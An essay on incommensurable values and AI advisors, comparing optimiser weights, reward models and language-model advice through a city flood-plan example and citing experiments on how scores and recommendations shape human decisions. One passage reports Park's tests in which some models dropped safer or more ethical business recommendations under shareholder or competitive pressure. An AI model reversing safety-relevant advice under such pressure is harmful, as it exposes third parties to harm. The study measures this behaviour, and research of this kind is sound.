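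The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen rejected that assumption. He distinguished optimising, or choosing an option at least as good as every other, from maximising, or choosing an option that is not worse than any other. If A and B are incommensurable, the mayor can't optimise, but she can maximise by choosing either. She might choose A because the contractor can start sooner, or because a coin landed heads. An observer would be mistaken to infer from her choice that she values a life at some number of hectares. Chang disagrees with Sen about what justifies a choice. She thinks a choice can be objectively rational only if the options are related in some positive way, such as parity, and truly incomparable plans are not.

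There is some experimental evidence against the general claim that every choice reveals a ranking. In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) used real incentives to test whether people are sometimes unable to rank uncertain prospects. Even flexible models in which people rank everything could not explain many of the choices that violated the standard economic model of decisions under risk. The experiment did not involve deaths or wetland.

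### When a price misdescribes a harm

Some philosophers object to a common measure even when people can rank the options. Raz imagines someone offering a man a large sum to leave his wife for a month. The man may be indignant, and Raz thinks this is partly because being a companion includes refusing to compare companionship with money. For Raz, someone willing to make the comparison is unable to have that kind of relationship, but is not irrational. Raz does not conclude that companionship is worth more than money. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

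Elizabeth Anderson argues that we value things in different ways and often have no good reason to compare their overall worth. Ranking every work of art would be pointless, for example, and ranking the ways to spend a free Sunday afternoon would leave no room for whims. Her most serious example is a woman who can save her dying mother only by giving up a friendship. Anderson thinks the woman should ask what she owes her mother and her friend, instead of adding up what each is worth.

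Chang replies that people sometimes need to make the comparisons Anderson calls pointless, and that few choices are like deciding how to spend a free Sunday. She adds that two goods can be comparable without sharing a common property, so a difference in their roles doesn't prove that they are incomparable.

Anderson's example still shows what a flood score can leave out. A city that forces a household to move may owe it notice, a hearing and a new home. If the score counts the move only as a loss, a large enough gain in wetland appears to make up for it entirely, but the city still has duties to that household whichever plan it chooses.

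The legal scholar Cass Sunstein applied similar ideas to government in a 1994 article, "Incommensurability and Valuation in Law". He argued that putting different goods on a single scale can conflict with people's considered judgements about what those goods are. A person who valued a friend in the same way as a sum of money would have misunderstood friendship. Sunstein wanted officials to see the effects of a regulation separately, with their differences in kind intact, but he did not conclude that these differences make it impossible to choose. He later headed the White House office that reviews regulations and became a prominent defender of cost-benefit analysis.

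Cost-benefit analysts reply that their figures don't describe what a person is worth. A figure like FEMA's $11.6 million per death can come from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $116 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $11.6 million to prevent one expected death, without any of them agreeing to die for that amount.

The analysts also argue that refusing to set a price leads to more deaths. Tammy Tengs and John Graham estimated in 1996 that 185 life-saving measures in the United States prevented about 57,000 deaths a year, and that spending the same money on the most cost-effective measures could have prevented about twice as many.

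The argument also applies to deaths and wetland. Suppose a city spares 10 hectares of wetland in the north, although one more person dies as a result, and destroys 100 hectares in the south to prevent one death. Each decision may be defensible on its own. If the city had made the opposite decision in both places, the same number of people would have died and it would have kept 90 more hectares.

This is a good argument for making trade-offs consistently, but it doesn't show that the city needs a dollar value for a life. Tengs and Graham compared deaths prevented per dollar, and an official can spot the wasted 90 hectares by comparing the two decisions in deaths and hectares. A common price becomes more useful when many agencies make thousands of decisions and nobody can compare them all. In that case, the agencies can address Sunstein's worry by publishing the separate effects along with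 the total.

### From "incommensurable" to "no total"

If the mayor is right that Plans A and B are incommensurable, and neither is worse, the city can reasonably build either one. If it follows a total that happens to favour A, it makes a permissible choice, as it would by tossing a coin. Incommensurability alone therefore doesn't show that the advisor should withhold a total.

One problem is that an advisor makes a false statement if it presents Plan A as better. It can fix this with a label such as "Plan A comes first with these weights, but other reasonable weights favour Plan B". The need for this label does not show that the advisor should leave out the total.

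The argument also depends on a premise about who may settle the choice. If the values don't determine which plan to build, someone has to decide, and that decision may belong to the mayor, the council or the voters. Andersson and Herlitz observe that incommensurability can leave room for agency, individual freedom and creativity. An advisor that picks the weights makes that decision itself, and if the mayor believes the total is a finding, she may never realise that she had a choice.

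This premise is about authority, and no theory of value can establish it. It may be false in a particular case. A mayor who understands that neither plan is better can ask the advisor to break the deadlock with a formula. A public body can also choose the weights openly before anyone applies them, as the US transplant network does for allocating lungs. In both cases, the people with the authority to decide have used it, and an advisor that reports a total is carrying out their decision.

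There can be a reason to withhold a single score even when the options are fully comparable. A patient may have the right to refuse the treatment that is best for her, and a single score can make it harder for her to see what she would be accepting or giving up. The lack of a common measure is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for withholding a single score.

Even if the harms of Plans A and B have no common measure, the advisor can still tell the city to drop Plan D, because Plan C dominates it and is better on every account of value discussed here. To leave the choice between A and B to the mayor, the advisor must also recognise that their harms lack a common measure. McCay, who writes about law and AI, thinks developers may need to build the ability to recognise such choices into their models.

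## How machine-learned advisors build trade-offs into their advice

An AI advisor's design determines whether it can tell the mayor that neither Plan A nor Plan B is better. An optimiser usually works from one combined objective, so it can't give that answer. A language model can, but its trade-offs are much harder to inspect than an optimiser's.

### Coefficients in an optimiser

Scalarisation means training or running a machine on one objective that combines several. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, gives the example of a self-driving car. At every time step, its planning software compares possible paths by a cost such as:

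cost = w₁ × danger + w₂ × discomfort + w₃ × delay + w₄ × drift from the lane's centre + w₅ × energy used

The car takes the path with the lowest cost. Engineers set the weights by testing them in scenarios, and according to Wang, nobody claims the result is a defensible ethical judgement about risk. The weights still fix an exchange rate at which the car accepts w₃/w₁ units of extra danger to avoid one unit of delay.

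The Copenhagen flood optimiser does the same with kroner as its common scale. An optimiser's exchange rates also affect which plans people see. If the objective puts a low price on wetland, the search may discard every plan that spares it, so the mayor never gets to consider one. But an auditor can at least open the program, read the coefficients and run the search again with different ones.

### Preferences in a language model

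A language model has no list of coefficients for deaths and wetland. Developers first train it to predict text and then train it further on judgements about its answers. In one common method, raters see two answers to the same question and pick the better one. A second model, called a reward model, learns to give each answer a number r that fits those picks:

P(a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

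The developers then adjust the language model to produce answers with higher rewards. They can also write a set of principles and have a model judge the answers by them, a method called constitutional AI. The trade-offs in the model's advice come from the text, picks and principles together, and are spread across billions of parameters. Wang points out that developers settle the trade-offs between goals during training, usually through a single reward, before any user asks a question.

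### What a forced choice leaves out

Suppose a developer asks raters whether an advisor should recommend Plan A or Plan B, and three of them click "A". The developer's data then contain three identical entries, even though the raters hold different views. One thinks A is better. Another thinks the plans are exactly equal and tossed a coin. The third thinks that neither plan is better and that they aren't equal, and chose A because its button was on the left.

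Collecting more picks doesn't fix this. Suppose many raters also judge Plan A+, the version of Plan A that spares five more hectares. They split evenly between A and B and between A+ and B, but 90% of them pick A+ over A. No set of rewards fits all three results. If each comparison has the same number of raters, the best fit puts B 0.58 above A and A+ 0.58 above B.

| Comparison | Share of raters | Reward model's prediction |
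|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

A system that maximises this reward would recommend B over A every time, although the raters had no overall preference between them.

A "tie" button would not help, because if A and B have equal rewards, A+ must have a higher reward than B. Wang considers adding a separate "incommensurable" button, but he expects that most people could not reliably tell incommensurability from indifference or uncertainty, and that a small panel of experts able to do so would not represent the public.

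A researcher can't tell from pooled picks whether raters are torn between the plans or firmly disagree with each other. The pattern in the table looks like the result of a small-improvement test, which would suggest that the plans are incommensurable, but it can come from raters who find the choice easy. If half of them care only about deaths and homes, and the other half would give up anything to save most of the wetland, they will also split evenly on A against B and on A+ against B. Asking each rater the same questions several times would help, though a torn rater might repeat her first answer.

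### Wang's argument about optimisers

Wang argues that AI systems designed as optimisers cannot recognise hard choices, by which he means choices between incommensurable options:

1. A system with several objectives either combines them into one or looks for the Pareto frontier, the set of options that no other option dominates.
2. A combined objective gives every option a number, so for any two options, one has the better number or they tie. The system therefore assumes that it can rank every pair.
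3. A Pareto frontier can contain two incommensurable options, but it can also contain two equally good options, or two where one is obviously better.
4. No later step in the process separates these cases, so the system cannot tell which choices are hard.

Wang's example of an easy choice is between preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake. Neither option dominates the other, because preventing the Holocaust doesn't provide the cake. For equal options, he imagines a shopper who is indifferent between a basket with three apples and four oranges and a basket with one apple and seven oranges. Neither basket dominates the other, so both would be on the frontier even if the shopper found them incommensurable.

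Wang also rejects using a system's apparent hesitation as a signal. An even split in its probabilities could mean that the choice is hard, that the options are equal, or that the system lacks information.

He thinks this failure matters most when no exact weighting is correct. If every ethics expert agreed that several ways of weighing efficiency against fairness were permissible, a combined objective still could not match their view, because it needs one exact weighting. He adds that people may distrust a machine that never finds a choice hard. In Jean-Paul Sartre's example, a student must either join the Free French or stay with his elderly mother, and we would think something was wrong with him if he found the choice easy. The argument from distrust is weaker, because it depends on how people react, and some may trust a decisive machine more.

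### Several reward models that must agree

Wang's proposed remedy builds on Hájek and Rabinowicz's idea that options are incommensurable when people may reasonably rank them either way. The system would contain several reward models, each with its own exact weights. It would rank one option above another only if all the reward models did, and would treat the choice as hard if their rankings conflicted.

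For the flood plans, one reward model could use equal weights and another the conservation group's weights, which put 0.6 on wetland. These are the harm scores, so lower is better:

| | Equal weights | Conservation group's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| Plan A+ | 0.329 | 0.591 |
| Plan B | 0.467 | 0.280 |
| Plan C | 0.470 | 0.396 |

The two models rank A and B differently, so the advisor would classify that choice as hard. They also rank A+ and B differently, as the small-improvement test requires. Both models rank A+ above A and B above C.

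The first two reward models both rank B above C, but a third with a weight of 0.1 on deaths and 0.45 on each of the other harms ranks C above B, which makes that choice hard too. If the developers included every possible set of weights, every choice between two options on the Pareto frontier would be hard, and the advisor would be no more help than the frontier itself. Someone therefore has to decide which weights are acceptable. That is still a value choice, but a city council may be able to agree on a range even if it can't agree on an exact number.

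Wang distinguishes his proposal from robust optimisation, which looks for an option that does well across a range of uncertain weights. Robust optimisation assumes that one set of weights is correct but unknown, while Wang's proposal assumes that no single set is correct. The mayor can't tell from disagreement between reward models which assumption is true of her priorities.

Wang has not tested the proposal and expects it to be slower and more expensive than a single objective. He also accepts that a system sometimes should not stop to identify hard choices, especially when it must decide quickly or often. A self-driving car that handed every hard choice to its driver would be useless and dangerous. He thinks the same is probably true of algorithmic trading, healthcare and military uses. Healthcare is too broad a category to exempt, since a patient choosing between surgery and medication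 often has days to think.

A city has months to choose a flood plan. The optimiser may make more small choices while building a plan than city staff could review. But the city could run the whole search several times, with a different set of weights each time, and compare the finished plans.

### From choosing to advising

Wang does not apply his argument about optimisers directly to language models. When someone asks a language model whether to visit Lisbon or Barcelona, he says, the model predicts text that plays the role of a decision-maker rather than choosing a holiday itself, and its objectives do not include seafood or architecture. He grants that advanced models can call a choice hard and explain which option is better on which value.

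The impossibility claim therefore doesn't carry over to advice. A reward model ranks answers, and an answer need not rank the plans it discusses. For example, the answer "Neither plan is better: A saves four lives and 800 homes, and B saves 350 hectares" can have the highest reward. Whether a language model gives such answers depends largely on whether raters and written principles favour them over a confident recommendation, and developers can change that.

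Wang's doubt about the training data does apply to language models, which may label a choice hard only because people often write that about similar choices. He thinks a model could learn to label hard choices accurately in theory but not in practice, because so little human data separates them from ties and uncertainty. A user can roughly check the label by changing the options. If the model still labels the choice hard after Plan A is changed to spare five more hectares, the label is consistent with the small-improvement test. The label is meaningless if it stays the same even when Plan A spares all the wetland and saves every life.

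### Goodman and the reward hypothesis

In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) concludes more broadly that AI cannot and should not resolve hard choices. He follows Chang's view that the options in a hard choice are on a par. He argues against the computer scientist Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, which holds that everything we mean by goals can be understood as maximising the expected total of a single numerical reward, on the grounds that no such number can represent options on a par.

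He also rejects Stuart Russell's proposal that machines should learn what people value by watching their choices. If, as Chang argues, committing to an option creates a new reason for it, then the person has no complete set of preferences for the machine to discover before they commit.

Computer scientists have also debated the reward hypothesis on technical grounds. In "Reward is enough" (2021), Sutton and three colleagues argued that maximising reward could produce the abilities we associate with intelligence. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied that a scalar reward is not enough, and recommended rewards with a separate number for each objective. In "The Reward Hypothesis is False" (2022), Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate proved that a standard scalar reward cannot express certain tasks, including some with several objectives. In 2023, Michael Bowling and colleagues worked out which conditions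 a person's preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold. One condition is that, for any two outcomes, the person either prefers one or is indifferent between them.

That result does not settle the philosophical question. One reward is enough for a mayor whose preferences meet the conditions, but a mayor who can't rank Plans A and B doesn't meet them. Engineers can avoid taking sides by recording deaths, households and hectares separately during training and producing one plan for each of many sets of weights.

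Goodman's main example is a hiring algorithm that must treat men and women fairly. He cites a survey with more than 21 definitions of fairness, and a proof by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues that three common conditions generally can't all hold at once. He concludes that some definitions are on a par, so people must commit to one, and that delegating this to AI would be "unconscionable". But the proof shows only that the conditions conflict, and one of them might still matter more than the others in hiring.

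### Chang's human in the loop

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines that recognise hard choices. She thinks it is too late to restrict machines to giving information, since banks already use algorithms to decide who gets a mortgage. If options are incomparable, or if the difficulty comes from uncertainty or vagueness, she would let a machine toss a coin. If they are on a par, she thinks nothing about the options themselves can justify a coin toss, so the machine should stop and wait for a person to decide.

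In an interview with the Oxford student newspaper Cherwell (*Ruth Chang*, 2026), Ruth Chang compares a machine that ranks everything to parents who choose their child's career, city and spouse. None of these choices has to be bad, but the child becomes the person the parents wanted. She says fixing this would be expensive and require rewiring the architecture of AI models.

Wang objects that Chang doesn't specify which kind of AI she means, and that Goodman, who wrote before ChatGPT, doesn't discuss language models. He says Chang also doesn't explain why machines must recognise hard choices, although people have long used ordinary software that can't. He argues that waiting for a person to decide would defeat the purpose of a self-driving car. Chang defines hard choices in terms of reasons, which Wang says no current AI responds to. He also sees nothing wrong with tossing a coin to choose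 between Lisbon and Barcelona.

These objections are weaker when the advisor is an AI. The mayor is already involved, so Chang's proposal only requires the advisor to add one sentence telling her that the decision is hers. A language model can do this without a new architecture. Chang's comparison with parents also suggests why the sentence matters. If hundreds of cities ask the same model about flood plans, they may all adopt the same trade-off, even though each city could reasonably have chosen differently.

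An advisor also avoids what Wang calls the Resolution Problem, because it can leave hard choices to the mayor. A person can settle such a choice by rethinking her aims, but no known AI system can change its own objectives in a comparable way, and Wang warns that building such a system could be dangerous.

### How far context shifts the advice

Park measured how easily language models change a recommendation when the context changes. He uses "behavioural feasible set" to mean the range of recommendations a customer can get from a model after its developer has trained it towards goals such as safety and honesty. He tested GPT-5 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, and Llama 3.1 8B both before and after this training.

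Park gave the models 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can either keep producing and monitor it or stop and find the source. In each dilemma, one option fits the developers' goals and the other favours something like profit or speed. Each model answered every dilemma 50 times without extra context, then 50 times under each of three pressures: a duty to shareholders, a financial crisis and strong competitors. Park counted a reversal when the safer or more ethical option got at least half the answers at first and less than half under pressure.

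| Model | Dilemmas where the safer or more ethical option led or tied at first | Reversals under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, before training towards these goals | 10 of 20 | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama, after it | 19 of 20 | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The two commercial models never reversed on physical safety or honesty. On harm to third parties, GPT-5 mini reversed in 78% of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 11%, so a company's choice of supplier can affect the advice it gets.

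Park also calculated how far a model's answers must move before they reverse. If p is the share of answers that favour the safer or more ethical option at first, the minimum distance is:

distance = ½ × ln(1 / (4p(1 − p)))

This distance is 0.51 when p is 90% and 1.61 when p is 99%, so a strong default is much harder to overturn than a moderate one. The trained Llama fits this pattern. It reversed in two of the four dilemmas with a distance below 0.3 and in none of the nine with a distance above 1.

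In a second experiment, the two Llama versions ranked five groups by priority in decisions such as cutting costs. Before the extra training, Llama put shareholders first in 69% of rankings and customers first in 8%. Afterwards, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. The average priorities were about as unequal as before, so the training replaced one set of priorities with another.

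Park's experiment is too narrow to support his conclusion that better prompting can't solve the problem. He tested three short, general pressures but no instruction that specified weights, such as "count one death as much as 80 displaced households". Refusing to reverse a recommendation can also be good advice, because the threat of bankruptcy doesn't make contaminated food safer. The untrained Llama's even split might reflect random answers as much as flexibility. All four models are small, so the rates may not hold for the strongest current models.

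### Prices and preferences in language models

*Cash or Comfort?* (2025) tested how much money six language models would accept for inconveniences such as waiting, with offers from €0.10 to €1,000. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek models consistently accepted modest sums, while Claude and GPT-4o required considerably more. Each model also became reluctant, in at least one scenario, to accept money for no inconvenience. When asked why, the models often called the offer suspicious. A fixed price per minute therefore doesn't fully describe their choices, though their caution may be sensible.

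*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) uses a more direct method. Before a language model produces a word, it calculates a number called a logit for each candidate. If the only candidates are "A" and "B", with logits z_A and z_B, then:

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−((z_A − z_B) / T))

T is the temperature, which controls how random the output is. If A's logit is higher by 1, the model picks A 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88% at 0.5. A researcher who only counts answers may mistake a change of temperature for a change of preference. Comparing the logits avoids this mistake because the gap between them stays the same. But one logit is always higher than or equal to the other, so this method can't record "neither is better" either. The paper also warns that a model that reasons well may still choose inconsistently. If its choices run in a cycle, somebody could take money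 from the person it acts for by offering it a series of trades, known as a money pump.

*Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) counts how often language models favour one value over another in everyday dilemmas from Reddit. A value's win rate against another is the number of times the model prefers it, divided by the number of dilemmas that contain both. The win rate shows which value a model tends to favour, but not how much of one value it would give up for more of the other. A model might favour care over growth in 70% of dilemmas because it gives care more weight, or because more care was at stake in those dilemmas.

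An advisor can avoid this guesswork by stating how much of one outcome it would trade for another. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) does this for language models that differ in cost and accuracy. A Pareto frontier doesn't show whether a cheap model that makes more errors is better than an expensive one that makes fewer, so the paper puts a dollar price on each error and varies it. In one case, a cascade, which tries a smaller model before a big one, did better than the big model alone at any price up to $10,000 per error. Readers who know roughly what an error costs them can tell whether the recommendation applies to them.

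### What OpenAI's guidelines ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* listed three broad goals, including preventing serious harm, and explained that the Spec describes how to balance them in practice. In October 2026, the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* reorganised the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

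Human agency is the value that bears most directly on trade-offs. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's objection to a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out consequences the user has overlooked and help her reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will decide as her decision.

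If the mayor asked which flood plan to build, a model that followed this guidance would mention the wetland that Plan A destroys and leave the decision to her. It could recommend Plan A without stating how it had weighed deaths against hectares of wetland, because the passage doesn't require an exchange rate or separate figures. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Model Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A mayor who wants each harm reported separately should ask for that explicitly.

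## What people do with one score and with a breakdown

A mayor who asks for the harms separately may still make the same choice she would have made from a total. A breakdown could help her notice an error, such as a forecast that leaves out a hospital. It could also help her make a better decision, if there is a right answer to compare it with, or notice a value choice, such as a formula that treats one death as equal to 80 displaced households. Researchers can easily plant errors and count right answers, so most experiments measure those, and few measure whether people notice a value choice.

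### Errors in a hiring dashboard

Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues (2023) compared one score with a breakdown directly in *Check the box!*. They asked 93 people, nine in ten of them full-time students, to pick five of ten applicants for each of two jobs. One group saw a single matching score for each applicant, while the other saw separate ratings for education, abilities and personality. In each task, the dashboard overrated two applicants who lacked an essential requirement and underrated one whose academic title it failed to recognise. Neither group could find these errors on the first screen, but both could click through to the details.

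The researchers predicted that people with the single score would check less (hypothesis 6) and choose worse (hypothesis 7). The results supported neither prediction.

| | Single score | Three ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Correct picks out of five, first job | 4.17 | 4.28 |
| Correct picks out of five, second job | 4.26 | 4.43 |
| Own rating of the decision, out of five | 4.06 | 4.05 |
| Seconds on the first screen, first job | 106 | 181 |

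The groups differed significantly only in the time they spent on the first screen, perhaps because three ratings take longer to read than one. They spent about the same time on the detailed pages and opened about the same number of them. The abstract's recommendation of less-aggregated data to improve decisions goes beyond these results.

People who opened more of the detailed pages chose better, but this may be because conscientious people tend to do both. A warning about system errors made participants check more but didn't improve their picks. The experiment could have missed a small benefit, since it had few participants and most of them got at least four picks right. It also tested a breakdown of merits, not harms, and nobody asked the participants whether they had noticed the relative weights of education and personality in the matching score.

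### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023 the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed "evaluative AI", which gives people evidence for and against each option and leaves out the recommendation. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, tested the idea on 375 people in Germany. They read 20 facts about a person, such as age and education, and estimated the probability that the person earned more than the median income. Each did this for four people. Kornowicz measured accuracy with the Brier score:

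Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the estimated probability, and o is 1 if the person earned more than the median and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

| Help | Brier score | Seconds per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request (evaluative AI) | 0.230 | 52 |

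The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the poor figure for evaluative AI may be due to chance. The AI's own score was 0.178, only slightly better than the score of people without help, so there was little room for any format to improve their estimates. In the evaluative AI group, 63% opened the evidence on both sides every time.

Kornowicz also asked the participants how they had decided. Those without help mentioned 3.1 facts about the people on average, while those who saw evidence without a recommendation mentioned 1.6 or 1.7. Withholding the recommendation therefore didn't lead people to rely more on their own reading of the case. Le and colleagues had more encouraging results in an earlier experiment, where participants put house prices into three bands. Evidence without a recommendation improved their decisions without slowing them down. They had six facts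 to consider, compared with 20 in Kornowicz's experiment, and they saw some of the evidence without asking for it.

### Verdicts that shift a trade-off

Incomes have right answers, so these experiments could not show whether a format changes people's priorities. Even where right answers exist, two people can be equally accurate and make different errors. Suppose two analysts each check 100 guilty and 100 innocent suspects. One misses 40 guilty people and accuses 20 innocent ones, while the other misses 20 and accuses 40. Both are right 70% of the time, but the second acts as if a false accusation were less serious. Psychologists measure this difference with the criterion:

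c = −½ × (Z(H) + Z(F))

H is the share of guilty people the analyst identifies, F is the share of innocent people the analyst accuses, and Z converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. The first analyst's criterion is about 0.29 and the second analyst's is about −0.29. A lower criterion means the analyst needs less evidence to accuse someone.

In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), 290 participants judged whether 16 words contained a given theme, and some had help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy was similar in every group. Compared with no AI, a recommendation lowered the criterion by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. The criterion was 0.09 lower for people who could explore the evidence but got no recommendation, a difference that could be due to chance.

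Each of these estimates has a standard error of 0.06, so the gap between 0.09 and 0.19 is not large. The experiment gives stronger support for the claim that recommendations shift the threshold than for the claim that evidence alone does not. Benk and Miller also conclude that experts are just as susceptible, but their participants were lay people, some of whom knew more about the task than others.

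A recommendation might lower the threshold simply because people treat it as more evidence. Green and Chen (2021), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, separated people's beliefs about risk from their decisions. They had 2,140 members of the public play officials who decide on pretrial release or on government loans for home improvements. They then compared decisions at the same level of perceived risk, with and without an algorithm's risk score.

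Suppose two groups both think that a certain kind of defendant has a 30% risk of missing court or being arrested. The group without a score detains 40% of these defendants, and the group with a score detains 50%. Since both groups forecast the same risk, the second group must be giving risk more weight against the defendant's freedom.

Green and Chen found shifts of this kind in both settings. In the pretrial cases, the score made people react more strongly to increases in risk, which raised the racial disparity in detention by 1.9%. In the loan cases, it made people more cautious at every level of risk, which cut government aid by 8.3%. The score covered only one side of each decision, and nothing reminded participants of how detention harms a defendant. A report that listed the risks separately but left out the harms of detention might have the same effect. Green and Chen compared decisions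 made with and without a score, so they could not test whether a fuller report would have prevented the shift.

Giving people full figures on both sides may not prevent it either. In *Adopting “blackbox” engineering advice*, Nandy, Herrera and Goucher-Lambert (2025) asked 90 people with some engineering training to choose between pairs of jet-engine brackets. One experiment had two goals, low weight and little bending under load, and another added a third, a short manufacturing time. Graphs showed each bracket's figure on every goal, and a simulated AI suggested one of the two. In some pairs, each bracket was better on at least one goal and the researchers ranked the two as equally good, so the AI picked one at random.

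With two goals, the typical participant followed these random suggestions 78% of the time. The suggestions had the most influence when the brackets differed a lot on both goals, which made the trade-off hard to judge. With three goals, participants followed the suggestions about 45% of the time, roughly what chance would give. The third goal may not explain the difference, because the two experiments took place two years apart with different people and different pairs of brackets.

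The participants didn't simply follow the AI's suggestions. When there were two goals and one bracket was clearly better, they chose the better bracket 73% of the time if the AI suggested it and 83% of the time if the AI suggested the other one. They trusted the AI most where it had nothing useful to add. This is worrying for a mayor who sees a table and a recommendation side by side, because the recommendation may decide the trade-offs that the table leaves open.

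Adding reasons to a verdict doesn't seem to weaken its influence. In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025) asked 1,269 people whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a tram that would kill five others. Each first read advice from ChatGPT, which some believed came from a human moral adviser. When the advice came without reasons, 77% of those advised to push the stranger said it was right, compared with 23% of those advised against it. With reasons, the figures were 70% and 27%. The reasons supported only one side, so a balanced account of each choice's drawbacks might have worked differently.

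People respond to the values behind advice when they can see them. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, measured the values of 121 people and showed them three AI advisors' replies to everyday dilemmas, such as whether to attend a friend's birthday or prepare for work. The first advisor recommended the option that the person's values favoured but argued from a competing value. The second argued from the person's own values for the opposite option, and the third matched the person on both. When asked which advisor they would consult, participants most often chose the second, with 40% of choices. They may have wanted an advisor to challenge them using values they already held. The result suggests that people look for more than agreement, although the experiment measured which advisor they preferred, not what they decided.

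### Scores at work

Participants in these experiments had no colleagues to answer to. In *Understanding Collaboration between Professional Designers and Decision-making AI*, Ogawa, Okafuji and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 designers at a Japanese company that makes online advertisements. An AI gives each design a single score for its predicted performance, and the designers have to keep revising until they beat the score of the best current advertisement, which they call a "win".

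Designers also used the score to justify their choices. One said that when somebody asks why an advertisement uses a certain image, the answer can be "Because it has a winning score". Another found it convenient to cite the AI when the sales team asked about the design, but worried that the AI was doing part of a designer's thinking.

Several designers complained that designs with high scores could look bad or be hard to read. The designers could therefore see the trade-off between an advertisement's performance and its appearance, but the score let them avoid explaining it to the sales team. One designer also said that a high score gave them the confidence to present bold ideas. Most of the researchers work for the company that developed the tool, and the designers work for its subsidiary, which may have softened the criticism.

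Other professionals largely ignore scores. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) examines transcripts of meetings about 207 reports of child abuse or neglect in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams decided which reports to investigate. Some of the teams, chosen at random, saw a score from 1 to 20 for the child's risk of being removed from home within two years. Caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores but discounted those in the middle and those that contradicted their own view. They said the algorithm relied too much on a family's past and lacked context. The researchers found only two cases in which a high score changed a decision.

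These caseworkers had the details of each report and could discuss it with colleagues, so the score was only one of many things they could consider. A mayor who has little information besides the total score may find it harder to dismiss.

### Picking the figure that suits

People can also cite a score only when it supports their decision. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) reports that judges in pretrial hearings selectively cited risk scores to justify punitive conditions.

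A breakdown gives people more figures to select from. In a 2004 experiment by the psychologists Michael Norton, Joseph Vandello and John Darley, men chose between two applicants for a job at a construction company, one with more education and the other with more experience. They tended to prefer the male applicant, and they treated whichever qualification he had as more important. Likewise, a mayor who already wants Plan B could say that wetland matters most, and one who wants Plan A could say that deaths matter most.

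A total makes this harder, as long as people fix its weights before seeing which plan those weights favour. But people can get the same protection without a total. Eric Luis Uhlmann and Geoffrey Cohen found in 2005 that the preference for men disappeared when participants committed to their hiring criteria before learning the applicants' gender. These experiments are about prejudice in hiring, where people have a motive to disguise their reasons. A mayor without a favourite plan may have no such motive.

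### Too many issues

A long breakdown can overwhelm people. In *From Overload to Convergence* (Parmar and Silpasuwanchai, 2026), 32 people played tenants negotiating with an AI landlord over one, three, five or seven issues, such as which utilities the rent includes. Each outcome on an issue earned the tenant a set number of points.

The tenants' share of the available points held steady up to three issues, then fell by 1.12 standard deviations from three issues to five and by another 0.97 from five to seven. Frustration and mental effort also rose. A display that highlighted the terms the landlord would probably accept eliminated the drop in points. But everyone used the display after four negotiations without it, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

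Three flood harms would be within this limit, while all 18 hazards in FEMA's index would be far beyond it. But the experiment is only indirect evidence about breakdowns. Every issue already had the same weight and the same unit, points, so the tenants had no values to weigh. They had trouble keeping track of offers and guessing what the landlord wanted, neither of which a mayor reading a table has to do.

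Research on hospital choice is closer to her situation. In 2007 Ellen Peters and colleagues found that people understood hospital reports better, and more often chose the better hospital, when the reports showed only the most important information. This is a good reason to shorten a breakdown, but it doesn't show that a single total would work even better. Somebody also has to decide which measures to leave out.

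### Dawes and simple formulas

The psychologist Robyn Dawes gave a different reason to prefer a total. In "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979), he argued that even crude weighted sums usually predict better than people do. In one of his examples, 80 judges used ten facts about each of 90 graduate students to predict their grades. The judges' predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the grades. A formula that gave all ten facts equal weight reached 0.60, and even formulas with random weights averaged 0.51, as long as each fact counted in the right direction.

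Dawes's explanation was that people know which facts matter but are bad at combining them. Kupfer and colleagues cite later research in which mechanical methods also beat intuitive judgement at selecting staff. A mayor who studies three columns and then decides by intuition may therefore apply her own priorities less consistently than a simple formula would.

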